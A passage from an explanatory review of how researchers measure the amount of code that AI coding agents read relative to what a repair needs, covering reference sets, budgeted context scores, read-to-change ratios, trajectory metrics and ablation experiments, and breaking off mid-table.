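They extract the line ranges that each run displayed, including lines returned by text searches, and discard any read they can't match to a definite place in a file. They then keep the lines that every successful run displayed. If one of two successful runs read lines 40 to 80 of a file and the other read lines 60 to 100, they keep lines 60 to 80. They label as optional any other line that a successful run read.

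Requiring agreement between all runs can exclude useful code, because two agents may learn the same fact from different places. If one successful run reads the first of two interchangeable helper functions and another reads the second, neither function is in the code shared by all runs. To recover such code, a language model reviews optional regions that the runs visited repeatedly, or that lie next to shared or edited code, and adds those it classifies as essential to the repair. The researchers then check by hand whether each region is relevant to the issue or just opened often by agents, and whether a successful solution plausibly relied on it.

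The final sets average 1,578 lines across 4.7 regions and span about three times as many files as the patches change. The repair didn't necessarily depend on the additional material. The average region is more than 330 lines long, which suggests that the runs often displayed large parts of a file at once. If two agents both display a whole file to read one function, the intersection contains the whole file.

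### Shared need and shared habit

When several successful agents read the same code, the task may have required it, or the agents may share habits. Suppose agents open a project's main configuration file in 60 percent of runs, whatever the issue, and the runs are independent. With two successful runs, the file enters the intersection for 36 percent of issues, and with four, for 13 percent. An average of 2.9 runs is therefore a fairly weak filter for habits. The model's refinement step can only add code, so only the human audit can remove such a file.

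One of the published examples may contain a habit of this kind. In scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, a function that compares two groupings of data multiplied two 32-bit integers and produced a number too large to store. The developers converted the numbers to a larger type before multiplying them, and added a test. The reference set for this issue consists of 21 lines around the faulty function and 5 lines in a test file. An engineer could make the repair from the function alone, since the issue quotes the faulty line and explains what goes wrong. The repair probably did not require reading the tests, though doing so is good practice and may help an agent check its work. LocAgent and three other systems built for localization returned the right function but not the test file, so they scored 0.5 for files.

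Zhang and colleagues evaluated some of the same models that produced the successful runs, so a system might score well because it reads the way GPT-5.4 does. Five general coding agents, all running GPT-5.4, reached 64 to 68 percent of the reference files. Results varied much more when other models ran in one of the same harnesses. Gemini 3 Pro reached only 37 percent, although it also supplied successful runs. Supplying runs therefore doesn't guarantee a high score, but this doesn't rule out some advantage for GPT-5.4.

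Failed runs could help distinguish the code an agent needs from the code it reads out of habit. If agents that fail to repair an issue read the test file as often as agents that succeed, reading it does little to explain the success. The reference sets draw only on successful runs, so they can't provide this comparison. Zhang and colleagues describe their sets as an approximation of useful context and accept that a valid solution may rely on other code.

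The main efficiency score, context efficiency, is even more lenient towards agents' habits. It is the share of selected lines that lie in either the reference set or the optional set, and the general agents scored between 74 and 83 percent. Because the optional set includes whatever else successful runs read, a detour by one of those runs can count as useful context. The score can therefore reveal when an agent selected code that no successful run read, but not whether the successful runs themselves read too much.

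### Repair from the selected code alone

To find out whether their scores matter for repair, Zhang and colleagues had models write patches with most of the repository hidden. Each system they test, called an explorer, selects up to five regions of code for an issue. They blank the lines outside these regions, which keeps the line numbers the same, and remove all other files. A fixed coding agent then writes a patch, and the original tests check whether it works. They ran the agent on 150 issues with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro and averaged the results.

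| Source of the visible code | Reference files reached (%) | Reference lines covered (%) | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference regions | 92 | 95 | 59.7 |
| CoSIL | 54 | 79 | 59.3 |
| Codex | 65 | 19 | 50.3 |
| Claude Code | 67 | 15 | 48.0 |
| OrcaLoca | 13 | 3 | 45.3 |
| TF-IDF | 14 | 5 | 26.0 |
| BM25 | 8 | 2 | 12.7 |
| Random regions | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |

The reference regions do not reach 100 percent because some sets contain more than five regions. Codex and Claude Code are general coding agents, while CoSIL and OrcaLoca are systems built for localization. TF-IDF, like BM25, ranks code by the words it shares with the issue.

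The models did much better with the reference regions than with random code, which shows that the regions contain much of what these models need, but not that they are sufficient for every task. At least two agents with access to the whole repository had resolved each of these issues, yet the models failed on about 40 percent of them when they saw only the reference regions. Some of those failures must come from differences between models or from luck, and working in a mostly blank repository may also be a handicap. But for some issues, the reference regions probably lack code that the repair depended on.

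CoSIL's result suggests that many sets also contain code the repair didn't need. CoSIL found only about half of the reference files, but the models resolved almost as many issues with its selections as with the reference regions. CoSIL often returns whole files, so it may have supplied other code that served the same purpose, or the missing files may never have been necessary. The Codex and Claude Code results also suggest that some reference code was unnecessary, since the models resolved about half of the issues with selections that covered less than a fifth of the reference lines.

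OrcaLoca found almost none of the reference code, yet models given its selections still resolved 45 percent of the issues. Judging by its scores, it seems to have returned nothing for many issues. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models can repair some well-known issues from memory, because the resolve rate on easier issues fell when the models saw a quarter of the reference code instead of none. It is unclear whether memory explains OrcaLoca's result, but a repair made from an almost empty selection is poor evidence of which code the task required.

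### How well the scores predict repair

Zhang and colleagues report that their exploration scores correlate strongly with the resolve rate. The correlation was 0.95 for context efficiency and 0.93 for the share of reference files reached, where 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 means that they have no such relation.

Each data point in these correlations is a whole system, and only nine of the 14 systems are agents. The others are the reference regions themselves, the random selection and three simple retrieval programs. The correlation across all 14 will be high as long as agents beat word matching and word matching beats chance, even if the score doesn't separate good agents from mediocre ones. For the nine agents alone, the published averages give a correlation of only about 0.3 for context efficiency and about 0.2 for reference files. Nine systems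 are too few for a precise estimate, but these results give little sign that the scores predict which of two agents will make more repairs.

The rank correlations, which use only the order of the systems, are also lower. Context efficiency has a rank correlation of 0.74. The best predictor by this measure is the share of reference lines that a system covered within its first 100 lines, which has a rank correlation of 0.85.

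In a more controlled test, the researchers showed a model 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the reference regions. In a second version, they filled the missing space with random code from outside those regions. On easier issues, success stayed low until the model saw between 50 and 75 percent of the regions, and then rose sharply. This suggests that a repair often needs several pieces of code together, so one piece can look useless without the others.

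Random code did little harm when at least 75 percent of the reference regions were visible. When none were visible, it lowered the resolve rate by 7 to 9 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that missing code hurts more than extra code. If so, an agent that can't tell which files matter has a good reason to read more than the minimum. But the test used random code, and the extra code an agent gathers is more likely to resemble the relevant code, which could make it more misleading.

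### The next file a developer needed

Qin and Xie build their tasks from several points in a developer's work. Besides the tasks about tests and about the effects of an edit, they have 101 tasks in which a test fails and the agent must find the source file responsible, and 80 in which a reviewer comments on one file and the agent must find the other files it needs. A file counts as needed if reading it would materially help the agent take the correct next step. The repository stays as it was before the developers took that step, so the answer isn't already in the code.

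In practice, the labels for needed files come mostly from what the developers changed. For a review comment, the needed files are those the developers changed in their first valid response, apart from the file under review. For a failing test, they are source files that the eventual fix points to. The definition concerns what a developer has to read, but the labels stay close to where the patch made edits, so they usually omit files that a developer had to read but left unchanged.

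In one task from Tokio, a library for the Rust programming language, a reviewer looked at a test file and asked for one more test case. The labelled file is part of the library's own code, and the developers changed it after the comment. The comment alone gives little reason to expect a change there, although the title of the proposed change does name the function involved. An agent could have done what the reviewer asked by reading the test file and writing the extra case, without opening the labelled file.

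Qin and Xie avoid precision as a main score because unlabelled files can be useful, and they say their audit doesn't rule such files out. In a task from Clap, another Rust library, the developers made support for environment variables depend on an optional feature. The labelled files are two tests. The record also lists a configuration file as supporting material, but that file isn't in the scored set. An agent could sensibly open it to see how the project defines its features, but a precision score would count it as surplus.

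### A score with a limited budget

Instead of precision, Qin and Xie use a score that asks how much needed material fits into a limited space. A system ranks the files in a repository, and the evaluator adds them to a context in that order until it reaches a budget of B tokens, cutting off the last file if necessary. Let G_i be the set of needed files for task i, N the number of tasks, L_ig the length of needed file g, and m_ig(B) the number of its tokens that fit. Then

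BCY@B = (1/N) × Σ_i (1/|G_i|) × (number of files g in G_i with m_ig(B) ≥ min(τ, L_ig))

where BCY stands for Budgeted Context Yield, and τ is the number of tokens that must fit for a file to count. The standard score sets τ to 1.

Suppose the budget is 8,000 tokens and a task needs two files. A system ranks an unrelated 3,000-token file first, a needed 6,000-token file second and the other needed file third. The unrelated file and 5,000 tokens of the first needed file fill the budget, so the score is 0.5. Without the unrelated file, part of the second needed file would also fit, and the score would be 1.

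Unrelated files thus lower the score only when they come before needed ones and leave too little room for them. This avoids treating unlabelled files as waste, but it also lets a system fill the whole budget on every task without losing points. Among the eight retrieval methods tested on all 345 tasks with needed files, the best result at 8,000 tokens was 0.38.

A file can also count as found when very little of it is visible, but this hardly affected the results. When Qin and Xie raised τ from 1 to 128 tokens, no method's score fell by more than 0.01. A bigger problem is that most of a needed file may be irrelevant. The median needed file has 515 lines, but in the three groups of tasks with line-level labels, the median labelled passage has 27 lines and takes up less than 5 percent of its file.

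### Tasks with nothing to find

In 82 of the 427 tasks, the right answer is that the repository contains no needed file. Qin and Xie took 50 of these from real issues whose cause lay outside the repository. In one, a user of the Python testing tool pytest reported a crash caused by a defect in Python 3.13.0. The other 32 are artificial controls that pair an issue with the wrong repository.

The reference set for these tasks is empty, so precision is 0 as soon as the agent opens any file, and recall is undefined. But the files it opens aren't necessarily surplus, because an agent often has to look around before it can conclude that the cause is somewhere else. A maintainer who received the pytest report might well check how pytest shuts down its threads before blaming Python. The number of files opened would be more informative if researchers compared it with the number that a competent engineer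 opened on the same issue.

Qin and Xie tested only retrieval programs on these tasks, so the results don't show how agents behave. Each program returned files unless its highest relevance score fell below a threshold. On the real issues, all three programs did worse with the threshold than without it. The program that did best without a threshold succeeded on 50 percent of the tasks, and its success rate fell to 29 percent with one. The programs either failed to recognize an outside cause or returned nothing for too many tasks that did have needed files.

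### Runs that miss the needed files

When a task had needed files to find, the agents that Qin and Xie logged often missed them. The agent with the most misses ran GPT-5.4-mini and read only 3.2 files per task on average. Codex, with about six recorded file events per task, missed less often. When the agents reached a needed file, they usually did so early, at a median of the second or third event.

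In a separate experiment, Codex could only list folders, search, read files and submit a selection, and its success varied greatly with the kind of task. It found at least one needed file in 91 percent of the tasks with a failing test, 42 percent of those about related tests, and 26 percent of those that began with a review comment. A failure message contains direct clues, but a review comment may not indicate which file the developers later changed. Some of the misses are therefore due to poor searches, while others may be due to labels that no one could have predicted from the information given.

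### Starting the agent with supplied files

In a small pilot with 45 tasks, Qin and Xie varied which files the agent started with. They used the same restricted version of Codex, with GPT-5.5 and a limit of 16 tool calls, and the agent submitted up to three files at the end. It started with only the task, or with the task plus random unneeded files, files chosen by a retrieval method, or the needed files themselves. The table omits one of the three retrieval methods, which gave results similar to the other two.

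| Material supplied at the start | Tasks with a needed file reached (%) | Tool calls | Tokens read afterwards | F1 of submitted files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 3.7 | 2,137 | 0.32 |
| Random files, none needed | 73 | 8.5 | 3,682 | 0.34 |
| Files chosen by word matching | 80 | 6.2 | 2,244 | 0.40 |
| Files chosen by two combined methods | 80 | 5.4 | 1,857 | 0.40 |
| The needed files | 100 | 4.2 | 1,736 | 0.63 |

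Even when the agent started with every labelled file, it made slightly more tool calls than when it started with nothing, and read another 1,736 tokens. According to the labels, anything new it read was surplus. But if the agent could not tell that the supplied files were the right ones, it had reason to check, and the labels may have left out other files it needed. Its F1 of 0.63 shows that it often failed to submit exactly the labelled files, even though it started with them.

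The random files had the largest effect on how much the agent read. They more than doubled its tool calls, from 3.7 to 8.5, although they contained nothing the task was supposed to need. The agent also reached a needed file in 33 of the 45 tasks, compared with 23 when it started with no files. It seems that without supplied files it stopped searching too early on some tasks, and that the extra searching after it received irrelevant ones turned up files it would otherwise have missed. But the F1 of its submitted selections rose only from 0.32 to 0.34. Qin and Xie ran each condition only once per task, so the small differences between the retrieval methods may be due to chance, but the rise in tool calls is harder to explain that way.

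## Counts and ratios from records of agent runs

A trajectory makes it possible to count how much an agent read without first deciding what the task needed. The simplest such measure divides the number of files whose contents the agent saw by the number of files it changed:

read-to-change ratio = files read / files changed

### The read-to-change ratio

If the agent in the 12-file example changed the same two files as the developers, its ratio is 12/2 = 6. The calculation needs no reference patch, so it also works for everyday requests that don't have one. The ratio is undefined when the agent changes no files, even if that was correct because the fault was outside the repository.

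When an agent has read every file it changed, the ratio is the inverse of the agent's precision measured against its own edits, in this case 1/0.17. The ratio therefore has the same weakness as edit locations, because it also counts files the agent had to understand but not change as surplus.

The ratio also depends on what counts as a read and what counts as a change. Suppose that, in the same run, text searches displayed matching lines from 8 more files that the agent never opened. Of the 12 files it did open, it opened 4 twice, and 3 were existing tests. It also wrote one new test file.

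| Counting rule | Read | Changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each opened file counts once, and the new test is ignored | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Files seen only in search results also count | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Every opening counts, including repeats | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Test files do not count as reads | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| The new test file counts as a change | 12 | 3 | 4 |

All five rules are defensible, so a ratio means little unless the counting rule is stated with it. *RepoMirage* includes files whose contents appear in search results, counts repeated reads of a file once, and excludes temporary files, logs and version-control data. In this example, it would count 20 files as read.

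When agents read only parts of files, counting reading steps and counting lines can rank them in opposite orders. In *ContextBench*, GPT-5 averaged 5.9 reading steps per task and 119 lines per step, while Devstral 2 averaged 22.2 steps and 12 lines per step. Devstral 2 took almost four times as many steps, but multiplying the averages gives about 700 lines per task for GPT-5 and 270 for Devstral 2, so GPT-5 read more than twice as many lines.

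On benchmark tasks, the ratio is usually lower than in the example. *RepoMirage* found that GPT-5 read an average of 2.15 files in the SWE-bench Verified tasks it resolved, and only one file in 54 percent of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 3.97. More than 80 percent of the tasks in that set need edits to a single file, so these averages probably mean ratios of roughly 2 to 4. Zhang and colleagues found that successful runs consulted an average of 4.3 files and changed 1.4, a ratio of about 3.

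### Coverage, redundancy and drop

With a reference set, researchers can compute precision and recall as well as totals. *Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of why coding agents fail after reaching the right code, computes both against the reference patch, separately for the files, functions and edit targets in each trajectory. The separate scores distinguish wide reading from careless editing. An agent that read 12 files and edited only the right 2 would have a precision of 0.17 for files and 1 for edits.

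*ContextBench* follows the reading step by step and compares it with the code that experts marked. Let C_t be the code that the agent saw at reading step t, A_t all the code it had seen by the end of that step, R the reference set and T the number of reading steps. Coverage over time is the average recall across the steps:

coverage over time = (1/T) × Σ |A_t ∩ R| / |R|, summed over t = 1 to T

Redundancy is the average share of each step's code that the agent had already seen:

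redundancy = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ |C_t ∩ A_(t−1)| / |C_t|, summed over t = 2 to T

The third measure, evidence drop, uses the list L of code that the agent submits along with its patch:

drop = 1 − |L ∩ R| / |A_T ∩ R|

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Devstral 2 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage over time | 0.658 | 0.616 | 0.591 | 0.529 |
| Redundancy | 0.708 | 0.672 | 0.487 | 0.558 |
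| Evidence drop | 0.196 | 0.435 | 0.179 | 0.431 |

The results table in *ContextBench* does not give the unit for the 43.5 percent of needed context that Devstral 2 saw but dropped. The unit is probably not files. Devstral 2's final lists had a file recall of 0.66, so if it had dropped 43.5 percent of the needed files it saw, it would have had to see more needed files than there were.

*ContextBench* measures efficiency by coverage over time, since the score is higher when an agent finds the needed code early. But reading on after finding everything also raises the score. Suppose the five needed files in the 12-file example were the first, second, fourth, sixth and eighth that the agent opened. Stopping after the eighth would give a score of 0.60. Opening the four remaining files, none of them needed, raises it to 0.73, because each adds a step with a recall of 1 to the average.

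Redundancy measures repeated reading, not the reading of unneeded code. An agent that opened a hundred irrelevant files once each would have a redundancy of 0, but reopening the faulty file to check an edit would raise it. Redundancy also depends on the unit. If an agent reads lines 1 to 100 of a file and then lines 101 to 200, the second step is entirely redundant when counted by file and not at all redundant when counted by line. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both the best coverage and the highest redundancy, which *ContextBench* attributes to a tendency to return to files it had already opened.

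Evidence drop measures the share of needed code that the agent saw but left off its list. It does not measure surplus, because unneeded code does not enter the formula. If the agent in the example lists only 2 of the 5 needed files, its drop is 0.6, whether it opened 7 unneeded files or 700.

A high drop also does not prove that the agent ignored the code. *ContextBench* interprets it as a sign that much of the retrieved code goes unused in the patch. But an agent may learn from a file how a function behaves and use that knowledge in its repair without listing the file. The instructions also tell agents to leave out test code, so any tests in the reference set would automatically increase the drop.

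### Files read and pass rates

If agents read too much, runs with more reading might fail more often. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared the working habits of ten agents on SWE-bench tasks. An agent using Claude 3.5 accessed an average of 2.41 files per task, compared with 1.66 to 1.90 for the others. Oderinwale reports that each model usually has a tipping point beyond which accessing more files is a sign of struggle.

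The published plot, however, shows the pass rate against the number of files changed, not the number read. Pass rates fell as agents changed more files, steeply for older models and more gradually for newer ones. This is weaker evidence about reading, because an agent can read twenty files and change only one.

Task difficulty confounds both relationships. Suppose an agent opens 2 files on each easy task and resolves 80 percent of those tasks, and opens 8 files on each hard task and resolves 30 percent. Runs with 8 files then pass less often than runs with 2. But the agent may have needed all 8 files on the hard tasks, and if so, reading fewer would have lowered its pass rate further. Oderinwale similarly suggests that success may depend on how easy a problem is to pinpoint.

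The averages in *RepoMirage* fit the same pattern. GPT-5 read 2.15 files per resolved task and 2.83 per task overall, which implies about 4.1 per failed task. DeepSeek-V3.2 read 3.97 files per resolved task and, by the same calculation, about 6.3 per failed task.

One of Oderinwale's comparisons allows a rough adjustment for task difficulty. Two harnesses, SWE-agent and Agentless, ran on the same 289 tasks. Agentless follows a fixed 13-step procedure, so its success or failure on a task gives a separate indication of how hard that task was.

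| Result for Agentless | SWE-agent's steps when it passed | SWE-agent's steps when it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 20.4 | 33.3 |
| Failed | 30.7 | 36.8 |

SWE-agent's successful runs were about 10 steps longer on tasks that Agentless failed than on tasks that Agentless passed, so difficulty accounts for some of the length. Within each row, failed runs were still 6 to 13 steps longer than successful ones. This doesn't show that the additional steps caused the failures, because an agent that can't find the bug will keep looking. The steps also include edits and tests. SWE-agent was more than twice as likely to make five or more consecutive edits in its failed runs on tasks that only Agentless passed as in its successful runs.

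Other comparisons link more steps and more browsing to success. Across the models, browsing made up a larger share of actions in passing runs than in failed ones. Claude 4 took an average of 65 steps and resolved 59 percent of its tasks, while Claude 3 Opus took 17 and resolved 12 percent. In Claude 4's runs, 60 percent of transitions between consecutive actions were from one file read to another. Claude 4 is also stronger in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that reading helps. The longer failed runs aren't evidence that reading is harmful, either.

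### References built from several passing runs

Comparing runs on the same task removes differences in task difficulty. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, use this approach to judge how an agent worked as well as whether its patch passed. They started with 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all in the OpenHands harness. Forty-seven tasks had at least five passing runs, enough to build a reference. Those tasks account for 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed and 679 failed.

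The method first labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. The label depends on what the agent has already done, so reading a file for the first time can count as exploration and reading it again after an edit as verification. The method then merges several passing runs into a graph, which it uses as a reference for scoring. Equivalent actions share a point in the graph, which branches where the runs took different routes. Two reads can count as equivalent if they show the same function, or if their line ranges overlap by at least 30 percent. A run is never scored against a graph that includes it.

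The program checks runs against this reference for five kinds of waste. "Unnecessary exploration" means inspecting files outside the known successful routes. For each kind of waste, the last two columns in the table give the average number of wasted steps in the runs that had it.

| Label | Passing runs affected (%) | Failing runs affected (%) | Steps wasted, passing | Steps wasted, failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
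| Unnecessary exploration | 6.1 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Redundant steps | 50.7 | 47.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Blind retries | 46.0 | 44.9 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Regression loops | 38.7 | 39.5 | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| Cyclic patterns | 33.6 | 44.5 | 4.6 | 7.8 |

Unnecessary exploration is about 1.6 times as common in failing runs as in passing ones, the largest such difference for any label. It is still rare, averaging about 0.12 steps per passing run and 0.18 per failing run. Some of the difference may reflect task difficulty, since the harder of the 47 tasks contribute more of the failures.

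These low numbers do not show that agents rarely read more than they need, because the program does not count anything in the merged reference as waste. If one passing run in five opens a certain unneeded file, a reference that merges five independent runs will include that file with probability 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67, and the program would then not count it as waste when other agents open it. Zhang and colleagues began with the code that all successful runs had read, so the same file would have entered their initial set for fewer than 1 percent of tasks with three runs. Merging runs keeps different good strategies from being counted as waste, but it does the same for detours that successful runs happened to take.

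The choice of runs affects the scores as well. In a test on one task, Sahoo and colleagues merged ten combinations of passing runs, each in every possible order. The choice of runs explained 64 percent of the variation in scores, and the order explained the rest.

The overall quality score adds little information about surplus reading. Sahoo and colleagues rated 20.2 percent of passing runs as "Ideal" and 10.7 percent as "Lucky", where the agent reached a working patch through a poor process such as repeated blind attempts. Unnecessary exploration appeared in 6.6 percent of the Ideal runs and only 0.8 percent of the Lucky ones. The Ideal runs were longer and more thorough, which gave the agent more chances to leave the known routes. Only five of the 122 Lucky runs were categorized as excessive exploration. All five came from GPT-4.1 and averaged 50 steps, of which the program counted only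 about 3 as waste.

### Reading after sufficiency

Another way to use a trajectory is to find the point at which the agent had seen everything in the reference set, and count the reads it made after that. If an agent makes n reads in total and sees the last missing part of the set on read s, then

reading after sufficiency = (n − s) / n

In the 12-file example, the fifth needed file was the eighth opened, so the result is (12 − 8)/12 = 4/12, or 0.33. If the reference set were only the two changed files, and those were the second and fourth opened, the result would rise to 8/12, or 0.67, because the agent made 8 of its 12 reads after seeing both.

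This measure ignores any surplus gathered before the set was complete, so it penalizes searching less than precision does. The perfect searcher in the earlier ten-file case had an average precision of 0.29, but its reading after sufficiency is 0 in every run. An agent that opens seven obviously unrelated files before the one it needs, and then stops, also scores 0. The measure therefore concerns only whether an agent stops, and it is undefined for a run that never completes the set.

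An agent may also be unable to tell when it has seen enough. Suppose it finds a bug in the third of ten files, and there is a 20 percent chance that one of the other seven contains a second copy. If it stops, it resolves the issue with probability 0.8. If it reads on until it finds a second copy or has read every file, it makes 6.4 more reads on average and is certain to resolve the issue. If resolving the issue scores 1, reading on is worthwhile as long as the penalty per read is less than 0.2/6.4, or about 0.03. But in four out of five cases no second copy exists, and the measure would count 7 of the 10 reads as coming after sufficiency.

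*ContextBench* describes a run that failed because the agent stopped searching too early. The bug was that Django, a Python web framework, ignored a time-zone setting when a project used several databases. The agent searched for a function name that occurs only in the code for MySQL, one of the databases Django supports. It saw the parallel folders for SQLite and Oracle in directory listings, and its own test reproduced the bug in SQLite, but it repaired only the MySQL code. An agent that habitually checks neighbouring modules would have avoided this mistake, but if the bug had been confined to MySQL, those checks would have counted as reading after sufficiency.

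The result is more informative when the task gives the agent a clear sign that it has finished. Once the agent has repaired the faulty line named in an issue and all the tests pass, it has much less reason to open unrelated modules. Reads that check an edit should also be kept separate, as in Sahoo and colleagues' labels, because verification naturally comes late in a run.

### Varying how much a task needs

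A single ratio can't show whether an agent reads a fixed amount of extra material or reads more of it as the task grows. Suppose two agents work on four tasks that need 1, 2, 4 and 8 files, and each agent reads and changes all the needed files.

| Files needed | First agent: files read | First agent: surplus | First agent: ratio | Second agent: files read | Second agent: surplus | Second agent: ratio |
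|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 3.5 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 2.25 | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| 8 | 13 | 5 | 1.6 | 48 | 40 | 6 |

The first agent always reads five files more than it needs, perhaps a project overview, some configuration and a few tests. The second reads five additional files for every one it needs, so only its surplus grows with need. On the smallest task, the two agents have the same surplus and the same ratio. As tasks grow, the first agent's ratio falls from 6 to 1.6 even though its behavior doesn't change, so a difference in ratio between two sets of tasks may come entirely from the sizes of the tasks.

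A straight line describes both agents:

files read = a + b × files needed

The first agent has a = 5 and b = 1, and the second has a = 0 and b = 6. Estimating a and b requires tasks with different needs, and preferably several runs of each.

A high b does not prove excess either. Finding one bug among ten equally likely files takes 5.5 reads on average, so finding eight in eight separate groups of ten takes 44. In that case, the second agent's 48 reads would be close to the best possible. If each issue named all the files it concerned, 40 unneeded reads would be very hard to justify. An experiment that varies the number of needed files must therefore keep the difficulty of finding each one constant.

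*RepoMirage* raises the demand for context by altering the repository while keeping the issue and the tests the same. It makes three kinds of change:

- It replaces direct imports of outside libraries with chains of four intermediate files.
- It renames the file that needs repair, puts a wrapper folder in its old place and adds similar decoy files nearby.
- It moves constants out of the code into separate data files, with up to three constants in each.

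The researchers checked that the altered programs still passed their existing tests and that the developers' repair still worked. They then ran eight models on the original and altered versions in the same harness. The average number of files read rose from 4.77 to 13.24, and the average resolve rate fell from 66.8 to 49.8 percent. Five of the models were:

| Model | Files read, original | Files read, altered | Resolved, original (%) | Resolved, altered (%) |
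|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.20 | 6.76 | 75.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 2.83 | 7.04 | 65.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.66 | 14.32 | 70.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 4.66 | 26.90 | 69.2 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.32 | 24.94 | 70.6 | 54.4 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder-Next resemble the two invented agents. They read the same number of files in the original repositories and resolved almost the same share of issues, but in the altered repositories Qwen3-Coder-Next read nearly twice as many files as DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro read by far the most files in the original repositories, but its count grew by the smallest factor, 1.4, in the altered ones. Data from the original repositories alone would have shown that Gemini read the most, but not the difference between the other two.

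The experiment also shows that a correlation between reading and failure can be misleading. Reading and failures rose together because the researchers' alterations increased both. The required repair stayed essentially the same, so the read-to-change ratio probably almost tripled on average even though the models did not change.

It is harder to tell how much of the additional reading was unnecessary, because nobody measured how many files each altered task needed. An agent may have to open a decoy to rule it out, even though the repair uses nothing in it. But the agent can often ignore an import chain that leads to an ordinary library, and then it doesn't need to follow all four links.

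The trajectories suggest that agents had trouble using what they read. In the altered repositories, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 spent a larger share of their steps exploring before the first edit, and were more likely to follow one exploratory action with another. *RepoMirage* calls this exploration drift. In a further experiment, the agents' tasks included restoring missing links in the import chains. GPT-5's success rate on this task rose from 11 to 82 percent when the researchers described the general structure of the alterations without identifying the files involved. If uncertainty about that structure also caused the additional reading, the same description should reduce the number of files agents open.

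## Experiments that show a model less code

Researchers can use an ablation to test whether an agent's repair depended on the files it read, which a count of those files cannot show. An ablation is an experiment that withholds material and measures how the success rate changes. In the simplest ablations, a model writes a patch using only the issue and a fixed selection of code, and researchers run the project's tests to check whether the patch works.

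### How delta debugging finds a minimal set

Jia and colleagues ran many such tests to train SWEzze, a small model that selects code for a larger model to use in a repair. For each training issue, they started with the code a retrieval system had collected and looked for a minimal sufficient context, which is no longer sufficient if any single piece is removed.

Jia and colleagues first split each file into functions, and each function into blocks of consecutive statements. They treat class headers and code outside any function as separate pieces, and call the smallest pieces segments. Wherever the procedure omits code, it inserts a comment with the number of missing lines to mark the gap for the repair model.

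Next, they searched for a selection of files and functions that let the repair model write a passing patch. The full collection doesn't always produce one, because some of the code may mislead the model. A genetic algorithm creates a group of selections, keeps the most promising ones, swaps files between them, and adds or drops files and functions at random. It favours code in files that the developers' patch changed, code that the failing tests execute, and code that shares names with the patch. The search stops at the first selection that works.

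Delta debugging then shrinks this selection. Zeller and Hildebrandt described the method in 2002 as a way to reduce an input that makes a program fail. Here it removes code as long as the model can still repair the bug, starting with whole files, then functions within the remaining files, then blocks within those functions.

Suppose the remaining file has eight functions, A to H, and the model needs both C and F. The table shows the main tests:

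| Functions shown | Does the repair pass? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | No | This half is not enough |
| E, F, G, H | No | Neither half is enough, so try removing quarters |
| C, D, E, F, G, H | Yes | Discard A and B |
| C, D, G, H | No | Put E and F back |
| C, D, E, F | Yes | Discard G and H |
| D, E, F | No | Put C back |
| C, E, F | Yes | Discard D |
| C, F | Yes | Discard E |
| C alone, then F alone | No | Stop with C and F |

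The full method also tests small groups such as A and B by themselves, and in this example they all fail. Every test requires generating several patches and running the project's tests on each one, so starting with large groups saves time when most of the code is unnecessary.

The procedure tries to remove the lowest-ranked code first, so if either of two helper functions would be enough, it tends to keep the one that looks more like the developers' patch. The sets come from experiments, but they depend partly on how the developers fixed the bug.

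### The size of the minimal sets

Jia and colleagues sampled 10,000 issues from SWE-smith, a collection of 50,000 issues from 128 repositories, and used Qwen3-Coder-30b as the repair model. They obtained a minimal set of segments for 3,157 of the sampled issues. The retrieval system had collected an average of 49.6 segments per issue for these, and the minimal set kept an average of 4.15, or 8.4 percent.

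The average of 4.15 segments covers fewer than a third of the sampled issues. For the rest, the search found no selection of code that let the model make the repair. Some of these repairs were probably too hard for the model whatever code it was shown, while others may have needed code that the retrieval system missed. If the unsolved issues need more code than the solved ones, 4.15 underestimates the average for the full sample.

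The percentage also depends on how much code the retrieval system collected. The minimal sets kept more than 11 percent of the segments when the system had collected at most 20, and less than 2 percent when it had collected more than 200. At those rates, an issue with 20 segments needs about 2 and one with 200 needs at most 4, so the needed code at most roughly doubles when the retrieved code grows tenfold. Much of the surplus therefore reflects how the retrieval system works rather than what the tasks require.

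Some kinds of code were much more likely to be necessary than others. The sets kept 39 percent of segments that define data structures and types, about 10 percent of those linked to the fault by function calls, and 7 percent of general utilities. Before an edit, an agent is therefore more likely to find something it needs in a type definition than in a file of utilities.

Without the genetic algorithm, the number of issues with a minimal set fell by 52.7 percent. Delta debugging alone presumably has to start from all the retrieved code. If so, on roughly half of the 3,157 issues, the model failed with all of the code but succeeded with part of it.

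The search gives the model more chances to succeed, so this result is weaker evidence that extra code does harm than it appears. In the earlier example, a context with a 20 percent chance of passing on each of five attempts counted as sufficient with a probability of 0.06. If a search tries 20 such contexts, the probability that at least one qualifies is 0.70. Some of the contexts it found may therefore have qualified by chance.

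### Repairs with all, some or none of the supporting code

Jia and colleagues then tested SWEzze on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with three repair models not used in its training. Agentless chose the likely edit locations and retrieved related code as supporting context. The models received all of this context, none of it, or a selection. The table gives the number of issues resolved and also includes results for LongCodeZip, an existing program for shortening code.

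| Supporting code shown | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 266 | 239 | 200 |
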